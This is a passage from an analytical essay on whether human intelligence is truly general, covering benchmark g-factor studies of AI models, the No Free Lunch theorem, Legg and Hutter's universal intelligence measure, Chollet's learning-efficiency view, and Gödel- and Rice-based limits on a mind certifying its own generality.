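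Even the earlier fall is uncertain. With only seven models, chance can produce a strong common component. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores, the common component explained more than about 58% of the differences in one shuffle out of twenty. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When models all score close to the maximum on a test, their scores differ very little, which can weaken correlations even without any specialisation.

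Krakauer also argues that the common factor conceals trade-offs between skills, because most of the correlations become negative once he removes it. The method itself produces some of these negative correlations. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one test must then be below it on another. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to Krakauer's figure of −0.24.

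Larger samples confirm a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the differences. But Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that the dominant factor in such studies mostly reflects model size. When Kearns treated size separately, this factor disappeared and the analysis fitted the data better.

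The general factor in AI models' test scores resembles human g in that the correlations between tests are all positive, but its likely causes are different. Models vary a thousandfold in size and come in successive versions, each designed to beat the last on known tests, and neither is true of human adults.

### What each side predicts

If intelligence is many things, AI systems should remain much better at some tasks than others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look easy, and expect people to keep some advantages as long as humans and machines work differently. AI could then greatly exceed people in most respects without ever having resembled them. Kilov expects general intelligence to come from the steady addition of narrow skills, without a breakthrough in analogical reasoning. If Desmond and Haslam are right, people will stop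 calling each new machine intelligent as they learn what to expect of it.

If there is one underlying capacity, improving it should help with everything, including tasks nobody trained the system to do. A common factor should also remain after researchers control for a model's size, age and training data.

Thomson's theory and mutualism predict correlations between human test scores, as does the theory of a single general ability, so finding more of them won't show which is right. A more informative experiment would be to take two copies of an AI model, train one further in geometry, and test both on contract law. If a single capacity underlies both subjects and training can improve it, the trained copy would also score higher in law. If the abilities are separate, the extra training should help only where law and geometry use the same skills.

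## How the answer depends on which tasks are counted

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument about weights applies to any comparison between minds, because changing how much each kind of task counts can reverse the ranking. A task distribution is the set of tasks used to judge an agent and the weight given to each. LeCun and Hassabis seldom say which distribution they mean, although their disagreement about human generality depends largely on it.

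### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the No Free Lunch theorem against the idea of general intelligence, while Hassabis takes it to mean only that finite systems must specialise to some degree. The theorem is a family of results. David Wolpert published the first in 1996, for methods that learn from examples. In 1997 he and William Macready published a version for search methods, which look for the best of many options. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert restates the conclusion of both, that all methods perform equally well if every possible problem counts equally.

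For example, suppose that three kinds of berry grow on an island and that each kind is either safe (0) or poisonous (1), so eight islands are possible. A newcomer learns whether the first two kinds are safe and has to predict the third. The table compares a newcomer who assumes that the third kind is like the second ("copy") with one who assumes the opposite ("reverse").

| Berries 1, 2 and 3 | Is "copy" right? | Is "reverse" right? |
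|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Yes | No |
| 0, 0, 1 | No | Yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | No | Yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | Yes | No |
| 1, 0, 0 | Yes | No |
| 1, 0, 1 | No | Yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | No | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | No |

Each rule is right on four islands, and no other rule can do better. Whatever the newcomer learns about the first two berries, exactly two islands fit, and they differ only in the third berry, so any prediction about it is right on one island and wrong on the other. The theorem counts only predictions about cases the learner hasn't seen, because otherwise a learner could score well by memory alone.

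If only the first and last islands exist, all the berries on an island are alike, so "copy" is always right and "reverse" is always wrong. If the only islands are 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, the opposite is true. In general, a method's expected score is its average score over all problems, weighted by each problem's probability. Wolpert describes this as how well the method is "aligned" with the distribution. A method can still do well when the match is imperfect. If the two islands with identical berries have a probability of 0.4 each and the other six share the remaining 0.2 equally, "copy" is right 87% of the time.

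The theorem has an odd consequence for cross-validation, a common way for scientists to choose between methods. They hold back part of the data, train each method on the rest, and keep the one that best predicts the held-back part. Wolpert imagines a scientist who does the same but keeps the method with the *worst* predictions. Averaged over all possible problems, this scientist does just as well as the others. Almost everyone trusts cross-validation anyway, and Wolpert thinks this trust rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to state mathematically.

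The theorem is therefore poor evidence that humans are narrow, because it applies equally to every machine, as does LeCun's count of possible functions. Wolpert uses equal weights as a tool for studying unequal ones, and he stresses that the theorem is not a reason to favor equal weights.

But Hassabis can't avoid the theorem's conclusion just by pointing out that real problems are not spread evenly over all possible ones. Wolpert proves that methods also perform equally well on average across all possible distributions of problems, because for every distribution that suits "copy" there is another that suits "reverse". The claim that human learning suits the real world therefore needs separate evidence. The obvious evidence is people's success so far, which doesn't guarantee future success. This is David Hume's problem of induction, though, and it applies equally to everyday judgments, such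 as when it is safe to cross a road.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to them, because their definition of intelligence gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones. Its mathematical form is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the coins, and keeps them if the guess was right.
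- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a particular universal computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ means adding up the results for all computable environments (with total rewards of at most 1), and Υ is the agent's score.

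The weights are meant to reward agents for using Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Legg and Hutter give the example of a test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next number is 58. An agent that expected 58 would do badly in a world where simple patterns are more common.

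Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score on this measure because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off. They are much less sure how people would score. Humans should do well in extremely simple environments, but the human brain is "quite specialised" because a large part of it processes signals from human sense organs. They wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might score about as well as a person, and say that only experiments could settle it.

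Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness note that a computer can only approach the exact score in the limit, which makes it difficult to turn the measure into a practical test.

An invented example with just three environments shows how the measure works.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
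| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.003, or about 0.253. Agent B scores 0.100 + 0.113 + 0.028, or about 0.241. A is slightly ahead, although B does far better in two of the three environments.

The complexities depend on the reference machine, just as the length of a program depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in sorting command makes sorting programs very short. Suppose another reference machine has built-in instructions that suit the second environment, so the first environment now takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 2. Neither agent has changed, but A's score falls to 0.166 and B's rises to 0.303.

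Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple. They could point out that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. However, a fixed number of bits can change the weights greatly, since ten extra bits reduce an environment's weight to about a thousandth of its previous value.

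### A machine on which doing nothing is intelligent

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how serious the problem is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They studied AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter had designed, which gets the highest possible score on the measure when both use the same reference machine. They proved that when the measure uses certain other machines, AIXI scores close to zero while other agents score close to 1. They also proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

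For example, suppose an environment has two buttons. An agent that presses the left one first gets the maximum reward forever, and an agent that presses the right one first gets nothing forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the total weight, every agent that starts with the left button scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001, however well it does in other environments. A machine can also favour an agent that does nothing, by giving most of the weight to an environment in which any action leads to permanent punishment.

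Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Rejecting this conclusion as too strong requires a definition of a natural machine, to exclude reference machines on which one button decides everything. Nobody would seriously propose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but they also describe a failed attempt to define naturalness. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that the calculation has no stable answer.

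Another idea is to require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and some standard one. But someone then has to choose the standard machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also points out. The requirement also might not exclude many machines. By Leike and Hutter's calculations, a machine that strongly favours one agent can need only about ten bits to imitate an ordinary machine. The translation in the other direction gets longer as the favoured agent gets more complicated, so it can be short if that agent simply does nothing.

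The choice of machine matters much less for a system that only makes predictions, because it changes the total number of mistakes by a limited amount, and new data eventually correct a bad starting assumption. An agent that acts may never get those data. For example, someone convinced that a fruit is deadly will not eat it, so they will never find out that it is safe.

Leike and Hutter also prove that, over all computable environments, no agent is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, so no agent outranks another under every set of weights. If two agents ever act differently, some environment will reward the first for its choice and punish the second. A mouse would therefore do better than a person in some environments, though these might be strange. The claim that humans are more general than mice depends on either restricting the list of tasks or giving those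 environments little weight.

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, the preference for simple environments would still need a defence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by how well an agent makes decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. Wolpert similarly argues that learning methods that favour short programs do not refute the No Free Lunch theorem, because that preference is itself an assumption about which problems will come up.

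*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. An environment of 100 bits has a weight of less than 10^−30, and most of what people care about, such as bringing up a child or running a hospital, would surely take far more than 100 bits to describe. The measure avoids favouring human tasks only by giving each of them almost no weight, so an agent that failed at any one of them would lose practically nothing.

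### How efficiently a mind learns

François Chollet, whose examples of human weaknesses Yampolskiy used, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much experience it had, and how much the new situations differed from those it had already met. If two systems reach the same level of skill, the more intelligent one is whichever needed less prior knowledge and practice.

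Chollet thinks this is necessary because engineers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or with practice. For example, a program could store a huge number of video game situations, each with a good response, and always use the response for the closest match. With enough examples it could play any game well, but it would be no better at learning anything else. Chollet also describes OpenAI Five, which played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for players who were not champions to find ways to beat it reliably. It had learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

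Chollet distinguishes several degrees of generalisation, by which he means the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only what its designer has fully worked out | A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
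| Broad | Unforeseen situations within a wide field of activity | A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | Humans, and possibly some other species |

A program may cope with a photograph that is new to it only because its designer anticipated such photographs and built in the right knowledge, so Chollet also asks whether a situation is new to the designer. The nearest thing humans have to a designer is evolution. Human achievements count for more on his scale because people today handle many situations that no human met while the species was evolving. Reading a contract is better evidence of generality in this respect than recognising a face, for which evolution has had a very long time to prepare the brain.

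Chollet calls humans general only "in a limited sense". He uses "generality" for extreme generalisation within the range of human experience, and "universality" for an ability that would extend to every task anyone could practically tackle in our universe. He does not think universality is a reasonable goal for AI.

Chollet supports this with a comparison to physical fitness. If researchers tested people on a hundred-metre race, a marathon, swimming and sit-ups, the results would probably correlate, giving a physical g factor. The fittest person on Earth would still die on the surface of Venus, but bodies that evolved to run on the savanna can also climb Everest and play basketball, a much wider range of activities than evolution prepared them for. Chollet argues that human minds follow the same pattern. But the comparison probably understates the range of minds, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's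 deep-sea example does, because people can send machines where their bodies can't go.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue about Chollet's proposal that intelligence is efficient learning. One of its two speakers considers efficient learning a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Legg and Hutter had earlier argued that a definition of intelligence should not include efficiency, at least in the use of computing resources. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. But their measure gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from data, which brings their view closer to Chollet's.

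Chollet's measure still requires a choice of tasks. On islands where all the berries are alike, a newcomer who assumes this needs to test only one, and no learner could be more efficient. On islands where the berries alternate, the same newcomer learns nothing useful. Efficiency therefore has to be measured over some range of tasks, and Chollet openly chooses the human range. He writes that if human intelligence is a broad ability that works on human tasks and not much else, AI is a "fundamentally anthropocentric pursuit", and human tasks are the right tests for it. His ARC-AGI puzzles, which people and AI systems have both attempted, apply this approach.

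### Generality relative to a list of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds the choice of tasks into the definition. He writes AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), which means that agent A is an AGI given four things:

- T, a family of tasks
- μ, which here stands for the weights of the tasks and not for an environment
- Π, the method of scoring
- B, a budget of resources such as computing power, memory and time

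Without these, he argues, "A is an AGI" is undefined rather than false, much as "the train is moving at 50 km/h" is incomplete until someone says relative to what.

Given all four, an agent must satisfy nine conditions. The first is breadth, which requires the agent to be likely enough to reach a pass mark on a task drawn at random. It must also adapt to a new task within a limited number of attempts, benefit from earlier tasks, combine skills it already has, and cope with small changes to a task. The remaining conditions concern pursuing goals, using tools, judging its own chances of success, and obeying constraints.

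Suppose that a nurse meets the breadth condition if she fails at no more than 5% of tasks. She fails at 2% of the tasks that come up in her hospital, so she meets it. If we add one task that she can't do, such as finding her way by echoes, and give it 4% of the total weight, her failure rate rises to 5.9% and she no longer meets the condition.

Majumdar's proof doesn't support his conclusion that "arbitrarily small" changes to the weights can destroy an agent's generality. The proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the condition allows, which is 5% in this example. If the echo task had only 1% of the weight, the nurse's failure rate would be 3.0% and she would still meet the condition. No change that moved less than 3% of the weight could make her fail it. Only an agent already at the limit could lose its generality through an arbitrarily small change.

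His proof that generality depends on the distribution has a different weakness. It compares two single-task distributions, one with a task the agent does well and the other with a task it does badly. Deep Blue could satisfy the breadth condition on the first kind of distribution by playing only chess. The proof's conclusion is surely right, but the example shows that the formal condition does not require a wide range of tasks, so whoever chooses T and μ still has to decide how wide a range is enough.

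Majumdar also considers requiring an agent to do well however the tasks are weighted. All the weight could then fall on the agent's worst task, so its guaranteed score would be its score on that task. A perfectly general agent in this sense would have no weaknesses, and no human comes close to meeting that standard.

He writes that humans "do not satisfy any formal notion of generality", because their abilities reflect a narrow set of natural and cultural conditions. This claim is stronger than his own framework supports. If generality always depends on a task distribution, he can only say that humans lack it relative to some distributions. Relative to everyday human tasks they plainly have breadth, though they might not meet all nine conditions. Gick and Holyoak's experiment, for example, suggests that people benefit much less from earlier tasks when the new ones look different.

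The budget B helps explain why Hassabis disagreed with Goldfeder and colleagues. Hassabis set almost no limit on B, while Goldfeder and colleagues held people to the limits of real brains, so they would have disagreed even if they had judged people on the same tasks.

### Which tasks make humans general

The answer for humans is different for each of the following choices.

| Tasks that count | Are humans general? |
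|---|---|
| Every possible problem, with equal weights | No, and neither is anything else |
| Every computable environment, with more weight on simple ones | Unknown, and it may depend on the reference machine |
| Everything that any existing animal or machine can do | No, because of gaps such as echolocation |
| Every human occupation, all mastered by one person | No |
| Any one human occupation, after years of training | Yes, for most people and most occupations |
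| The everyday tasks of the society a person grew up in | Yes |

Humans count as general only when the tasks come from human life. This supports Goldfeder and colleagues' complaint that the usual argument for human generality is circular. But the argument is only partly circular because, as Hassabis pointed out, people have also mastered tasks that played no part in the evolution of the brain. Some of these tasks are weak evidence of generality, because people designed them to suit themselves. An aircraft cockpit, for instance, has controls that fit human hands and displays that suit human eyes.

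Physics is better evidence of generality, because nobody designed electrons to be easy for people to understand, and physicists can still predict their behaviour very accurately. So humans are general on a distribution that includes at least some problems that people did not design.

Tasks can be chosen without favouring human interests, but the resulting scores are less useful to people. If all tasks are weighted equally, every agent gets the same average score. Weighting environments by simplicity comes closest to a useful neutral choice. Simplicity has to be measured relative to a reference machine, and the choice of machine is arbitrary, but it need not favour humans. Even so, a high score might be a poor guide to how well an agent does the tasks people want done.

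Weighting tasks by how often they occur in nature still requires a choice, because a task needs a goal and someone has to decide whose goals count. If every living thing counted equally, most of the weight would go to the tasks of bacteria. Legg and Hutter similarly remark, about testing animals, that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. People who reject that result are relying on their own idea of what is worth being good at.

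Researchers could test how much the choice of reference machine matters in practice. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating their measure by generating random programs, treating each one as an environment, and testing agents in it. Researchers could give the same environments to people, animals and AI systems, then repeat the test with several simple reference machines. If humans ranked about the same each time, the choice of machine would matter much less than Leike and Hutter's extreme cases suggest. If their rank changed a lot, no single ranking could show how general humans are.

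## What a mind can establish about the scope of its own intelligence

Even if everyone agreed on which tasks count, people would still have to judge the scope of human intelligence with their own minds. They can show that humans can learn a very wide range of tasks, and they can discover tasks outside that range, but they can't show that they have found all of those tasks.

A person who claims to know how intelligent they are might mean that they know their rank, or how they compare with other people. They might instead mean that they know the range of tasks humans can learn, or even that this range is complete, so that no other mind could learn something humans can't. Psychologists have studied in great detail how well people know their rank, but knowing one's rank has little bearing on range or completeness.

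### How well people know their rank

The usual method is to ask people to estimate their own intelligence, give them a standard test, and correlate the estimates with the scores. *How Smart Do You Think You Are* (Freund and Kasten, 2011) combined 154 such correlations from 41 studies. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) averaged 22 earlier meta-analyses on a wider range of abilities, including sport, medicine and memory. These meta-analyses included more than 330,000 people in total, according to Iowa State University (2014). The most recent review, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), added newer studies to Freund and Kasten's data.

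| Review | People | Average correlation | Chance that the higher self-estimate goes with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freund and Kasten (intelligence) | 22,546 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Zell and Krizan (many abilities) | More than 330,000 | 0.29 | 59% |
| *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (intelligence) | 36,833 | 0.30 | 60% |

The last column converts each correlation into a comparison of two people chosen at random, assuming that estimates and scores follow a bell curve. Guessing would give 50%, so people know something about their rank, but not much. The three reviews share many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent reviews would be.

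Some of the inaccuracy comes from measurement error. In Freund and Kasten's data, 113 of the 154 self-estimates came from a single question, and a single answer is a noisy measure of what someone believes. Ten of the meta-analyses that Zell and Krizan used also gave figures corrected for measurement error, and the correction raised the average correlation only from 0.27 to 0.35.

People judged their own ability most accurately in foreign languages, where the correlation was 0.63, and least accurately in nonverbal skills such as telling whether someone is lying, where it was 0.09. Zell and Krizan think feedback explains the difference. Other people correct a learner's mistakes in French, but people rarely find out whether a stranger they trusted was lying. Judgements about specific skills were also more accurate than broad ones, with average correlations of 0.28 and 0.18.

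### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

A correlation doesn't show whether people rate themselves too high or too low. If everyone overestimated their score by 20 points, the correlation would stay the same. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning measured this error in tests of humour, logic and grammar. People in the lowest quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. The best performers slightly underestimated themselves. Kruger and Dunning proposed that people need the same skills to notice a wrong answer as to give a correct one. In *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware* (2008), Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Dunning and Kruger, defended this explanation with further studies.

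Critics reply that low scorers would overestimate themselves and high scorers would underestimate themselves even if self-estimates had nothing to do with ability. Suppose people at every level placed themselves at the 60th percentile on average. The lowest quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th percentile, would overestimate themselves by 47.5 points, and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by 27.5 points. In Fortune (2023), one critic described producing the effect this way with random data for 1,154 fictional people.

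The low scorers in such data really are overconfident, because nobody in it knows anything about their own ability. The demonstration shows only that low scorers needn't be *worse* judges of themselves than everyone else, as Kruger and Dunning had claimed they were.

Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala raised a related problem. Researchers typically use the same test to sort people into groups and to check their self-estimates, so someone who has an unlucky day lands in the lowest group and also looks overconfident. In a reply in The Psychologist, Dunning cited other evidence, including a 2021 study in which the people worst at telling fake news from real news showed little awareness of their failures. Freund and Kasten add that correcting for unreliable tests does not completely remove the difference between low and high scorers.

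The dispute has continued. Gignac and Zajenkowski reported in 2020 that people misjudged their intelligence by about the same amount at every level of ability. Hiller (2023) argued in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* that this result probably came from how they had recoded the self-ratings. According to the University of Bath, a study in *Psychological Review* again attributes the effect to flawed statistics.

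Whoever is right, the answer wouldn't show how broad human intelligence is. Rank, like the g factor, only compares people with one another. A species of general learners could be bad at guessing which of them was cleverest, while a very narrow species could be good at it. Researchers can check people's estimates of their own rank only because they have test scores to compare them with, and no such scores exist for the species as a whole.

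Applying Kruger and Dunning's explanation to humanity gives a version of the blind-spot argument: if humans lacked some ability, they would also lack what they need to notice its absence. This extends a disputed finding to a very different case, because in the experiments other people had the missing skill and could point out the mistakes.

Zell and Krizan's results give a modest reason for caution, because people judge themselves least accurately when the judgement is broad and feedback is rare. "Humans can learn almost anything" is an extremely broad self-assessment, and people rarely get feedback on it.

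### What success and failure show about range

In one respect, range is easier to establish than rank, because a single success shows that a task is possible. If an English speaker learns Finnish as an adult, then adults can learn Finnish. This evidence doesn't depend on introspection, which Thane Ruthenis partly relied on when he argued that humans are general.

Failing at a task proves less about what people can do than succeeding does. Nobody had officially run a mile in under four minutes before Roger Bannister did it in 1954, but the human body was already capable of it. To show that a task is out of reach, people need a reason why practice wouldn't help, or an example of another agent that does the task easily while people make no progress.

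Animals have often been that other agent. In the 1940s the Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch wondered how honeybees find their way when the sun is hidden but a patch of blue sky is visible. A bee that has found food returns to the hive and dances, and the direction of the dance points other bees towards the food. When von Frisch turned a polarising filter above dancing bees that could see the sky, they changed the direction of their dance. They were using the light's polarisation, the direction in which its waves vibrate, which people can barely see without an instrument. Von Frisch discovered this task, which people couldn't do unaided, because he noticed that bees succeeded at it in a way human senses couldn't account for.

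People can also learn about their limits from one another. In 1792 the English chemist John Dalton noticed that a pink geranium looked sky-blue to him by day and red by candlelight. He asked his friends, and all except his brother saw hardly any change. Dalton, then 26, had not realised that he saw colours differently from most people. He found out only because others had the ability he lacked, so comparing people with one another cannot reveal a weakness that everyone shares.

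Machines can now reveal an ability that all humans lack, as Dalton's friends revealed one that he lacked. Neural networks did this by detecting a patient's sex in a photograph of the retina. But researchers had chosen the question and labelled the photographs, so people could already describe the task. Finding a task that nobody could describe would be much harder.

### Questions that nobody can ask

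Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1970s that such limits must exist. He distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they aren't. One of his examples is a rat in a maze that requires turning right at every prime-numbered junction. Rats can learn complicated mazes, but he thinks no amount of training would teach them this one, because they have no concept of a prime number.

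Chomsky argues that children can learn a language from limited evidence because they are born expecting languages to have a certain structure, and that these expectations would make other conceivable languages very hard for them to learn. He compares the expectations to the genes that allow an embryo to grow arms and also prevent it from growing wings. If humans come to understand the world through similar inborn structure, that structure should also put some theories out of reach.

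This is good evidence that human minds have limits, but it doesn't show where those limits are. People have also extended their inborn abilities with writing, mathematics and instruments, much as they built aircraft to fly.

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn claimed to have found a specific limit on human understanding. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that property. McGinn believes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and argues that humans are closed to it. Introspection makes people aware of consciousness but not of the brain, while observing the brain shows them only cells and chemicals in space. He thinks theories based on such observations will only add more concepts of the same physical kind, so neither method can reveal the property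 that connects the brain to consciousness.

The last step is doubtful, because physicists have repeatedly formed concepts very unlike anything they observe, such as curved spacetime. Even if McGinn is right, consciousness would be a known gap rather than a blind spot, since people can state the problem and have argued about it for centuries.

Daniel Dennett used this difference in his reply. A monkey doesn't understand electrons, but it isn't puzzled by them either, so comparisons with animals provide no example of a creature that understands a question but can never understand the answer. Dennett also pointed out that Chomsky holds that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences, and asked why they couldn't then understand the series of sentences that best explains consciousness.

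Understanding every sentence of an explanation is not always enough to understand the whole. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle a problem about whole numbers, producing a 200-terabyte proof. A person could check any single step, but reading the whole proof would take about 380,000 years at a thousand letters a minute, counting each byte as a letter. The explanation of consciousness could also consist of simple steps but be too long for a person to read, although nothing suggests that it is.

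Dennett's point about the monkey also leaves open the more worrying possibility that humans are closed to some questions in the way that monkeys are closed to electrons. If so, humans won't be puzzled by those questions.

A result in logic shows how this could happen. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger studied statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication, such as "every number is either twice some number or one more than twice some number" (doubling is just adding a number to itself). He found a procedure that decides whether any such statement is true. But no formula in this language can express the idea of a prime number, because any set of numbers the language can define eventually follows a repeating pattern, and the primes never do.

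A mind that thought only in Presburger's language could answer every question it could ask, and it might well conclude that it understood numbers completely. But like Chomsky's rat, it could never learn the prime-number maze, because it couldn't express the idea of a prime. If it acquired multiplication, it could ask about primes. However, Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms that a program can list is enough to answer every question in arithmetic with multiplication. The mind would know much more but would, for the first time, face questions it couldn't answer, so unanswered questions can be a sign of a wider range.

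Unlike the rat and this imaginary mind, people have programming languages that can express any computable rule. They could list all possible programs in order of length and eventually write down the rule behind every computable task, including tasks that only a cleverer species would think of. Recognising the important rules would be harder, because a rule that takes 100 bits to write is one of about 10^30 strings of that length, and someone who came across it might see only meaningless symbols. So humans are probably not closed to any computable task in the sense of being unable to write down its rule, but they could easily never find the rule or understand why it mattered.

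### Gödel's disjunction and Benacerraf's argument

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, also from 1931, limits what a system can prove about itself. A program could print theorems of arithmetic one after another, including everything that follows logically from those it has already printed. Gödel assigned a code number to every statement and every proof, so that "this program never prints a contradiction" becomes a statement about numbers. He proved that if the program covers ordinary arithmetic and never prints a contradiction, it never prints that statement about itself.

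In a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society, Gödel applied his incompleteness theorems to the human mind. He concluded that either the mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no proof humans could conceive would solve. Both could be true.

To see why, suppose that the mind does not surpass every machine, so some program prints exactly the statements of arithmetic that humans could ever prove. Suppose also that human proofs are reliable, so the program never prints a contradiction. By the second theorem, the program never prints the statement that its output is free of contradictions, so humans can never prove this statement. They can't disprove it either, because it is true, so it is a problem that humans can never solve.

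If the brain is a kind of computer, as Hassabis and Deutsch believe, human mathematics will always be incomplete, with at least one true statement that people will never prove. People can know this without knowing which statement it is. This gap doesn't suggest that human intelligence is narrow, because every reliable machine has one too.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to rule out one of Gödel's options in 1961. He argued that people can see the truth of a statement that a given machine can't prove, so minds are not machines. Paul Benacerraf replied in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967) that this depends on how much people know about the machine. His reply leads to an argument about self-knowledge:

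1. Suppose that a program prints exactly the statements of arithmetic that a certain mathematician can prove, and that she can prove this about it.
2. Suppose she can also prove that everything the program prints is true.
3. No contradiction is true, so she can prove that the program never prints one.
4. That conclusion is itself a statement of arithmetic. Since she can prove it, the program prints it.
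5. By the second incompleteness theorem, a program of this kind prints that statement only if it also prints a contradiction.
6. The program prints only what she can prove, so she can prove a contradiction, and her proofs are worthless.

A mathematician whose proofs never contradict one another therefore can't be in the position the first two steps describe, but she may still be a machine. Benacerraf concluded that if he was a machine, he could not follow the advice to "know thyself", because he could not prove both which machine he was and that it was sound.

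The argument restricts only mathematical proof. A neuroscientist might scan the mathematician's brain and find very strong evidence that a particular program describes how she reasons. Gödel thought it conceivable that brain science would one day establish this with empirical certainty. The mathematician could also keep trusting her proofs, as mathematicians do, without proving that they are all reliable.

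It also has almost nothing to do with breadth. A program that only does arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, and teaching it law and cooking wouldn't change that. A person who knew their own program also wouldn't automatically know what they could do. The developers of a language model have a complete copy of it, but they still have to test it to find out what it can do. People, in contrast, knew they could learn languages long before anyone knew about neurons.

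### Majumdar's proof that no agent can certify itself

Majumdar applies a related theorem to generality. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no program can always tell whether another program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Suppose, for example, that someone had a program that could always determine whether another program plays chess. To find out whether some program X ever finishes running, they could write a new program that runs X and then plays chess. The new program plays chess only if X finishes, so checking it would show whether X finishes. Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case, so a perfect chess checker is impossible.

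Majumdar defines an AGI only by how it behaves across a chosen set of tasks. He assumes that every agent has a finite description, that a computer can simulate an agent's work on a task, and that some agents qualify as AGIs while others don't. Applying Rice's theorem, he concludes that no program can correctly determine from every agent's description whether that agent is an AGI. He adds that an agent could not certify its own generality, because it would have to run such a program to examine itself.

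Majumdar's definition undermines the proof because it gives every agent a limited budget. The chess example depended on the possibility that X would run forever. An examiner with a clock would stop the new program when its time ran out and record that it had failed to play chess. Rice's theorem covers the programs for every computable function, including programs that never finish. Majumdar shows that each agent corresponds to such a function. He would also need to show that every such function corresponds to an agent, but the budget excludes most of them.

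If the list of tasks is finite, an examiner could in principle test the agent on all of them and add up the results. If the list is infinite but the examiner can calculate the weights, testing enough tasks to cover 99.9% of the total weight would determine the agent's success rate to within 0.1 percentage points. That would show whether the agent passes unless its success rate is extremely close to the pass mark. The testing could take an impractical amount of time, but it is logically possible.

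Even without this problem, the proof would not support the conclusion about self-certification. Rice's theorem and Majumdar's formal result are both about a single procedure that has to be right about *every* agent, while a person who wonders about human intelligence needs to be right about only one kind. Computer scientists often prove things about a particular program that no general method could establish for all programs. In 2009, for example, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating system kernel of 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires. A checker can also be trustworthy without settling every case, if it answers "don't know" for the rest.

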